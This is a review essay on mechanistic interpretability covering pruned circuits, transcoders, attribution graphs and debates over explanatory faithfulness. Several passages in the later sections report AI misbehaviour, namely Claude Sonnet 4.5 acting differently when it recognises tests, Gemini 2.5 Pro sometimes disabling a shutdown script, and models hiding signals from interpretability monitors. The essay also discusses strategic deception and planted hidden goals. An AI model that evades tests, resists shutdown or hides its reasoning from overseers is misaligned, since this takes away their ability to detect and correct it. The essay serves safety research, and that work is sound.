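A 2026 replication shows that pruning can find a small circuit for a task that a model's training data would not teach. The replicator trained sparse and dense transformers on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks. The sparse models usually gave smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. The replicator then invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a phrase such as "when Leo went home," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Nothing in the stories would teach this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real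 version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is some reassurance, but a 30-node circuit would still be considered small.

Comparing activations before and after pruning showed how circuits can perform so well. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another node's value at the end of the sentence encoded the gender of the first person mentioned in the pruned model, but did not depend on that person in the full model. An attention head that focused on the name before pruning attended equally to every word afterward, and the circuit still worked because the signals the head copied were strong only at names. Removing these nodes from the full model might well harm performance, so Gao and colleagues' necessity test might not detect the change in their roles.

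The clearest failure came from a simplified indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 89 per cent of the opposite-gender prompts right and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it could not have relied on that method. The replicator pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss, but many of these scored close to zero on same-gender prompts.

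Part of the problem is that the final normalisation magnifies whatever remains after pruning, as it does after a single head is ablated. Holding the scaling at its original values does not fully solve this. It made circuits much larger, and it improved the same-gender results in the bigger of two models but worsened them in the smaller one.

The replicator concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. Even the case against the original pruning method is incomplete, because the replication set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the replicator later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would also have needed around 100 nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*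 (2026) supports sparse training without relying on small pruned circuits. It examines single weights in Gao and colleagues' model and in one from the replication, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an interpretable role, unlike those in dense models.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, instead of always ablating all of them. This would expose circuits that work only because the effects of the deleted nodes cancel. An adversary that could choose a new subset for every prompt might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Requiring one subset for a whole batch of prompts limits this. Such tests would probably produce larger circuits, as they did for Bushnaq and colleagues, so the 16-fold advantage of sparse models needs to be measured again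 with these tests.

### Replacing layers with transcoders

Sparse training requires a new model, whereas transcoders can be fitted to an existing one. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. It does not show how features at one layer produce features at the next, because the signal passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. A transcoder bypasses them. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a small number of active features:

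$$\hat y = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x + b).$$

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A signal that several layers repeat or strengthen can then appear as one feature instead of many. Anthropic used this method in its account of how Claude adds 36 and 59.

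To explain a model's answer to one prompt, they build an *attribution graph*:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference.
3. They draw a node for every token in the prompt, every active feature, every error term and each likely next token. The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
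4. They discard nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. Their usual settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input when everything except the features' own activation functions is held fixed. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports names in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

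This substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on the chosen prompt because the error terms make up any difference between them, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. Without error terms, and with attention free to change, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident.

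Researchers often compare transcoders by how much of the graph's influence passes through features rather than error terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, a new way of allocating features between layers raises from 0.577 to 0.617 the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt. Such scores measure how much of the substitute a researcher can read. A substitute with no error terms would get a perfect score even if it used a different mechanism from the original model.

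*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes substitutes built from the model's own most active neurons, with a trained linear correction. They matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed its activations less accurately. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a substitute preserves the model's behaviour, and some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce has little effect on that behaviour.

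### A transcoder that memorises

Chris Olah, one of Ameisen's co-authors, thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what the activations represent, while a transcoder models a computation, and it can get the right results by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

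$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The network treats every position separately. Olah trained transcoders on lists in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and they recovered the two ReLU features for each position almost exactly. He then made 5 per cent of the training examples the same list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

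$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

This happens because training penalises active features, and handling $p$ faithfully takes three of them, one for each 1, while the memorised feature handles it alone. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the list was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity. The features for the first three positions also stopped responding to $p$.

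A three-position version with round numbers shows the consequences. Let the memorised feature be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which adds its value to all three outputs. Let the ordinary feature for the first position be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and likewise for the other two. We can ignore negative inputs.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
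| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

If the training data consist mostly of the first two inputs, this transcoder reconstructs them perfectly and uses one feature for each. In a graph drawn from it, the network would appear to recognise the list $p$. Real models do memorise some texts, and a feature like this would be correct for those texts, so the graph alone cannot show whether the model or the transcoder did the memorising.

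The last row suggests a way to catch the error. Near $p$, raising the first input should raise only the first output, but in the transcoder it raises all three. The matrix of these slopes, one for each pair of input and output, is called the *Jacobian*. Olah added a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians,

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert^2.$$

Computing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, so he compared how the two outputs respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. This *Jacobian matching* removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three positions remained slightly distorted.

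A transcoder can exploit a loophole in this penalty too. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to some sparsity penalties, but it still has a steep slope. A sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduces the problem. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly might not be desirable anyway. If a real model represents one feature with ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which an explanation should leave out. Olah tested these ideas only on toy networks and presents them as preliminary, with low confidence.

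### Several steps turned into one

Olah notes that a transcoder replacing a single layer has little room to be unfaithful to the original model, because it has to predict that layer's actual output. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to predict every layer's output, but it can compute a later layer's output directly from an earlier layer's input.

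*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows the result in a hand-built network with a known mechanism. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$

with $g$ and $h$ defined in the same way for $c$ and $d$. The second layer computes

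$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, using a lookup table in the first layer and no features in the second. Four of its features each activated for one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The graph therefore has arrows from the inputs to $i$ but none from $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, so that $e$ and $g$ are both 1. Setting $e$ to 0 changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, but the graph predicts no change. Ordinary transcoders, fitted to one layer each, recovered both steps.

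The training objective favours the shortcut because an active feature can write to another layer with very little added penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together, so writing with equal strength to four layers doubles the penalty for writing to one, whereas using four separate features would quadruple it. Penalising each layer's output separately would remove this advantage. However, one person who tried something similar on a Qwen model saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

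Sixteen inputs are easy to memorise, but a lookup table might be impractical for a language model. The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the answer came from the first two layers.

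The two kinds of transcoder also led to different accounts of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a passage from a standard software licence. In the cross-layer graph, the completion looked like pure memorisation. The single-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". They also worked on an invented licence. These results favour the single-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and a single-layer transcoder can also produce features that are not in the model.

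Ameisen and colleagues had already seen this risk with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the graph would be unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

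### Checking a graph against the original model

Because a graph describes the substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test in the original model. They choose a group of related features and calculate how the MLP outputs would change if those features had different activations, often the negatives of the original ones. They then insert the changed outputs into the original model, run the later layers, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path, which supports the claim that the two paths run in parallel.

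They also tested the graphs more systematically across 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects a layer or two after a feature than for long chains of effects.

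These tests can refute a graph. If suppressing the Michael Jordan features had left "basketball" unchanged, that would have been strong evidence against the account. But some predictions are almost certain to succeed because, with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the arithmetic used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard only the knock-on effects as real tests. If the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, so the informative result is what happens to C and the word.

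The case studies test even these effects coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Sometimes they had to push features well beyond their normal values to change the output. They reasonably suspect that each experiment captures only part of a mechanism, so a successful intervention may reveal little about how much the features contribute to the output in an ordinary run.

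Another problem is that the features being changed come from the transcoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses replacing a feature for Texas with one for California, after which the model names Sacramento as the state capital. The answer comes from the original model, so the experiment tests more than the substitute. But the paper argues that this only reduces the problem, since the original may have no part that corresponds to the feature.

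Olah's memorised feature would probably pass such a test. Suppressing it on the input $p$ removes all three 1s from the layer's output, and any later layer that uses them will respond. The test shows what the feature's output does, but the mistake is in what activates the feature. To find that mistake, a researcher has to change the layer's input, for example by raising $x_1$ alone.

The skipped step in the four-input network would go undetected for a different reason. Suppressing the features that recognise the input lowers $i$ whether the signal travels directly or through $e$ and $g$, so both graphs lead to the same prediction. A researcher could tell them apart by blocking the connection between the two layers in the original model, but she would have no reason to try this if her graph lacked the intermediate step. Comparing it with a graph from single-layer transcoders might give her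 one.

### Which failures mislead

Olah divides complaints about transcoders into failures of *mechanistic faithfulness*, where the account of how the model works is false, and failures of *simplicity*, where the account is true but awkward. He worries more about faithfulness because a researcher can still learn true things from an awkward account, though he adds that many complaints involve both.

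The memorised list, the missing step and the pruned nodes that changed their roles are all failures of faithfulness. A reader who believed those accounts would make wrong predictions about the original network. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature seemed to cover only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word. If the features are otherwise accurate, the mechanism is harder to summarise, but the account of it is not false. The same is true of a transcoder that represents a circle of numbers with many separate features, or a pruned circuit with a few useless nodes left in it.

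Merging features across layers can be either kind of failure. If ten layers only strengthen the same signal, drawing it once simplifies the graph and loses little, but if one layer transforms the signal into something new, merging hides a step. Blocking the connection between the layers can distinguish these cases, because the behaviour should survive if later layers only repeat the signal and fail if they depend on an intermediate result.

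Omissions don't fit neatly into either group. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but cannot show why the model attended to it, because the graph holds attention fixed. That account is correct but incomplete, and it is misleading only if someone takes it for the whole mechanism. Error nodes at least mark where an explanation is missing. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

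Some researchers care about faithfulness only when a false account leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In a discussion of the cross-layer result, one of its authors replied that two models could both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. An explanation that attributed one model's method to the other would still be wrong, even though their answers always matched. The error would also matter to anyone who wanted to change the model, because damaging a running total and damaging a carried digit would produce different mistakes.

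## What the gap means for the research programme

Researchers who agree that today's circuits explain only part of what a model does still disagree about what to do next. Some want to tighten the tests until only a full explanation can pass. Others judge a method by what it lets people do, even if its explanation is partial or only one of several possible explanations. Sceptics doubt that large models have explanations short enough for anyone to understand.

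### Stricter tests or practical results

Leo Gao, first author on the study of weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and eventually a full understanding of how networks work. He compares this to using a debugger, which quickly shows a programmer which of her assumptions were wrong. With print statements, she learns only a little from each run and can form a misleading picture. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming against its developers.

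His other argument concerns future models, which will probably differ greatly from current ones. Someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works cannot tell when the repair will fail, but knowing why it works would give them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao proposes measuring progress with two kinds of test. The first replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from a written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. If the explanation is "active on names of cities" but the model also uses the feature for football clubs, performance should fall. This test bears directly on explanatory adequacy because it checks the description of a part as well as the part's effect. The second is causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues' own circuits do not yet fully pass. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the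 strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and tighten them. He admits that researchers have little incentive to do this, because a stricter test doesn't make new results look more impressive than old ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit, which has 1,664 channels (64 in each head), with the circuits from sparse models. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the replication with the nonsense rule shows that a small circuit can misrepresent the full model. Gao also acknowledges that his team trained new models to be interpretable, which makes the comparison harder.

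Two 2024 studies, cited by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give some support to his claim that understanding carries over between models. In these studies, the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components changed. If that is typical, the account of the computation generalises, but a list of heads is of little use for the next model.

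Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, used to share Gao's hope. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, reports that Nanda now thinks its most ambitious version is "probably dead". Nanda sees no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy very capable ones. His team explains its change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles one they expect in future models, and trying the simplest methods first.

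Their best argument comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how low the reconstruction error was for a given number of active features, but they could not say how useful a lower error was. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. Such discoveries don't require an SAE's dictionary of features to be unique.

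Google DeepMind's main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need to find the circuit the model uses to recognise a test. SAE features did not work better.

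In some cases the team did not need to look inside the model. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

A proxy task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point, and a commenter on his post adds that training a model against an interpretability signal encourages it to hide whatever the signal detects.

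Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In a study by Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This is a good test because the answer is known, but a goal that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than one planted deliberately.

The two camps' views are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Nanda's team regards full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and would welcome a complex method that succeeded on a real task. The camps disagree more about small models. Nanda's team considers GPT-2 small too artificial to be a good default subject, while Gao thinks that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Hu and colleagues' examples support Gao's view, but they involve the kinds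 of narrow task that Nanda's team finds uninformative.

### Whether large models have compact explanations

The sceptical case in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older online debate, begins with how much of a model's performance the explanations leave out. If a circuit or dictionary recovers only part of that performance, the rest depends on something nobody has explained. The losses in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition show that this is still a problem. The debate's opening statement also contains the concession that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail.

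A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible in principle, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Looking up one question at a time does not help, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. A researcher could settle for good but imperfect arguments, but self-repair and negative heads make even those difficult. The commenter says this weaker goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

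The best reply is that a system can contain a great deal of information and still work in a simple way. A telephone directory has no short summary, but anyone can learn how to look up a number in it. In a real model, the copy suppression rule accounts for most, but not all, of what head 10.7 does directly. This answers only part of the objection, because the remainder matters a great deal to someone who wants to be sure that the head does nothing else, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know what the head mostly does.

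In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël raises the possibility that deception is diffuse, so that no single part of a deceptive model is deceptive. A diffuse mechanism can still be explained, like the attention to recent tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues found spread over several heads. But deception might also come from parts that are harmless on their own, such as one that tracks what the user believes and another that plans several steps ahead. A researcher could then label every part correctly and still miss the deception, because it would arise from how the parts combine.

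Compact explanations might also exist only for small regions of the input space. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether every such region could have its own mechanistic explanation even though no single explanation covers all inputs. Chen and colleagues' search for a circuit without three particular edges is a small example, since it succeeded only when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. If this is common, an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which region a new prompt belongs to.

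Gao accepts that fully understanding networks might not be possible, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because the benefit would be large if it succeeded. The evidence does not settle whether full understanding is possible, because a failed search looks the same whether the model has no compact explanation or the researchers have chosen the wrong parts. The sceptics' arguments are strongest against the promise that interpretability can rule things out, and much weaker against using it to explain particular behaviours.

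### What the proposed reforms would catch

Whichever goal researchers choose, they should not claim more than their experiments show. Lin and Liu ask anyone who makes a causal claim about a model to state that the claim is causal, name the strategy that connects the evidence to it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They take this norm from econometrics, where an economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who took part are comparable with those who did not.

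A researcher who had to test whether a patch activates a dormant pathway might patch the whole MLP as well as one direction inside it. Makelov and colleagues used this comparison to show that a direction they had found was misleading. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary recovers the network's own features and that these features cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues' experiments are evidence against both. If earlier SAE papers had stated these assumptions, readers would have known which conclusions depended on them.

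In Lin and Liu's follow-up audit, neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, though they read only the abstracts. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at least informally. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that disclosure is unclear, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

Researchers cannot disclose an assumption they have not noticed. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that choosing the variables comes before causal inference and is a matter of judgement. Two teams could state every assumption behind their circuits, one made of heads and the other of subcomponents, and both could still be using the wrong parts. The post recommends reproducing the process by which researchers label their variables, and says this matters more than rerunning their code. For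 example, a second team that labelled GPT-2's negative name movers from ordinary text would probably not have called them name movers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, as a statistical safeguard, running the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Testing hundreds of patterns at the 5 per cent level will produce some correlations by luck, and a standard correction removes them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. It may not be luck, because random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains.

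The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of randomised copies. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, and several take no more compute than one run of the network.

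Such a test would have caught the non-linear alignment maps that fitted an algorithm to untrained Pythia models. It would not catch a parasite feature, and it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network, as in the two-pathway example. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" acknowledges this second limit and recommends reporting every explanation that fits. The paper also applies its standard to the pragmatic view, because a method can appear useful on a task for reasons that a randomised comparison would expose.

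Another problem is that researchers test new methods in different ways and cannot easily compare them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark that sets common tasks, models and prompts. The benchmark has two tracks and keeps some of the test data private.

The first scores methods for finding circuits. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, then the circuit's faithfulness is

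$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and compute two scores from the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of edges kept. The first rewards circuits that perform well, and the second penalises any departure from the full model. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 5 in a circuit that leaves out the negative heads. Its faithfulness is 1.25, which raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.25 in the second.

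These two scores don't depend on one arbitrary choice of circuit size, but they give very small circuits little weight, even though people are most likely to present small circuits as explanations. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range of sizes, so a method could fail on all of them with little effect on its score. Both scores also measure behavioural faithfulness, so two circuits with few edges in common can both do well. Mueller and colleagues partly address this by training a network to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then checking whether a method ranks that circuit's edges above the others. However, success on a built-in circuit may not carry over to one that a model learned by itself.

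The second track takes a variable from a proposed algorithm and scores how well a method locates it in a network's activations, by testing whether swapping the located features changes the output as the algorithm predicts. DAS did best, while SAE features were no better than single neurons. The result is a useful warning about SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that DAS finds what the network uses, because DAS learns from the same kind of swap that the track scores, and parasite features also pass such swaps. Neither track tests whether the proposed algorithm is the right one.

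Hu and colleagues set out how to reason from a score to an explanation. They ask researchers to treat the choice of heads, neurons or features as a hypothesis, and to show that the network uses the information it represents. Researchers should then find out what each part does, beyond showing that it matters, and work out how the parts depend on one another. Circuit studies often merge these two steps. Finally, researchers should check what stays the same across conditions and revisit their choice of parts if necessary. At every stage, they should ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement.

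An experiment on mice shows how researchers can move from identifying parts to explaining how they are organised. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each side might work alone, hold a spare copy of the plan or depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. So either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If they had silenced only one side, the region could have looked unimportant, much as GPT-2's name movers did when they were ablated.

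These principles would count against calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the evidence shows only that the transistor matters. They would also have prompted someone to ask whether one head or several attend to previous tokens. But they don't specify how many rival explanations a researcher must consider or when she may stop, and an experiment can distinguish only between explanations that somebody has thought of.

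Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers can help clarify the field's concepts. For example, interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside a model and for the property that the direction represents. Philosophers call the first a *vehicle* and the second its *content*. Keeping the two apart would make researchers less likely to infer "this direction is the model's carry" from "this direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one". Similarly, researchers who look for deception inside a model need to know what would count as deception and whether the model has the kinds of state that lying requires, which no patching experiment can settle.

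Williams and colleagues also reject the search for one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This criterion can't distinguish between two circuits that serve the purpose equally well. Philosophy can show that a claim goes beyond its evidence, but researchers still have to run the experiments needed to support it.

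### Which uses need an adequate explanation

The dispute between Gao and Nanda is easier to judge separately for each use of circuit explanations, because some uses need only claims about causes and effects. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions support such claims but not necessarily predictions of a model's behaviour.

| Use | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests | Changing the direction changes the behaviour |
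| Editing | Stopping a model from learning a misleading cue | Removing the cue's directions has the intended effect |
| Finding a place to monitor | Flagging answers about people the model does not recognise | The signal keeps going with the behaviour |
| Predicting untested behaviour | Expecting a model to misread a very long nested list | The account of the computation |
| Ruling out a hidden mechanism | Declaring that a model has no hidden goal | The account, and its completeness |
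| Filing with a regulator | Documenting how a system ranks job applicants | The account, whoever produced it |

Steering needs causal correctness and a check for side effects. But the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was also meant to show how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, which requires the steering direction to represent awareness of being tested and little else. Google DeepMind describes this as a core difficulty. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone, so the measured rate of misbehaviour depends partly on which direction the researchers choose. The experiment establishes that steering changed the behaviour, but more evidence is needed to show that 8 per cent is the true rate.

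The editing example comes from a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that Nanda's team supervised. All of the training data contained a misleading cue, and Casademunt and Juang could not change the data. During training, they removed the directions associated with the unwanted concept from the model's activations, which stopped the model from learning to rely on it. They could check the result by testing the model, without knowing how it would have used the cue.

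A monitor can work without a full explanation of the circuit. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe can detect a signal that the model never uses. Causal evidence that the model depends on the signal gives some reason to expect it to last, since the model cannot simply lose it. There is such evidence for the features that track whether a model recognises a name. Steering with them makes the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it doesn't know when it could have answered correctly. A developer could therefore monitor these features to flag answers that are likely to be invented, without tracing the rest of the circuit.

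Prediction is a more demanding test of an explanation than intervention. Gao and colleagues could predict their model's mistakes on long nested lists because they knew what its two attention heads computed, not merely that the heads mattered. The explanation in the forum puzzle passed its intervention tests but failed on a new input.

Ruling something out is harder still. In Marks and colleagues' exercise, a team succeeded by finding the planted goal. If a team finds nothing in an ordinary model, the goal may not exist, or their methods may have missed it. Compact proofs can guarantee some properties of a network's behaviour, but so far only for very small networks. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. It is most dangerous when a search finds nothing, because the team would report the same result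 whether the model was safe or the search had failed.

A regulator's needs depend on how it will use the explanation. It needs test results to confirm that a safeguard works on a fixed set of cases, and a circuit adds little. But it would rely on the account of the computation to judge how a hiring system will treat applicants unlike those in the tests. Mahale's searches of GPT-2 small show how easily reasonable settings can lead analysts to contradictory accounts, so a single circuit would not be enough. A provider would also have to report the assumptions behind the circuit, how the method used to find it scored on a randomised network, and any other circuits that passed the same tests but predict different decisions.
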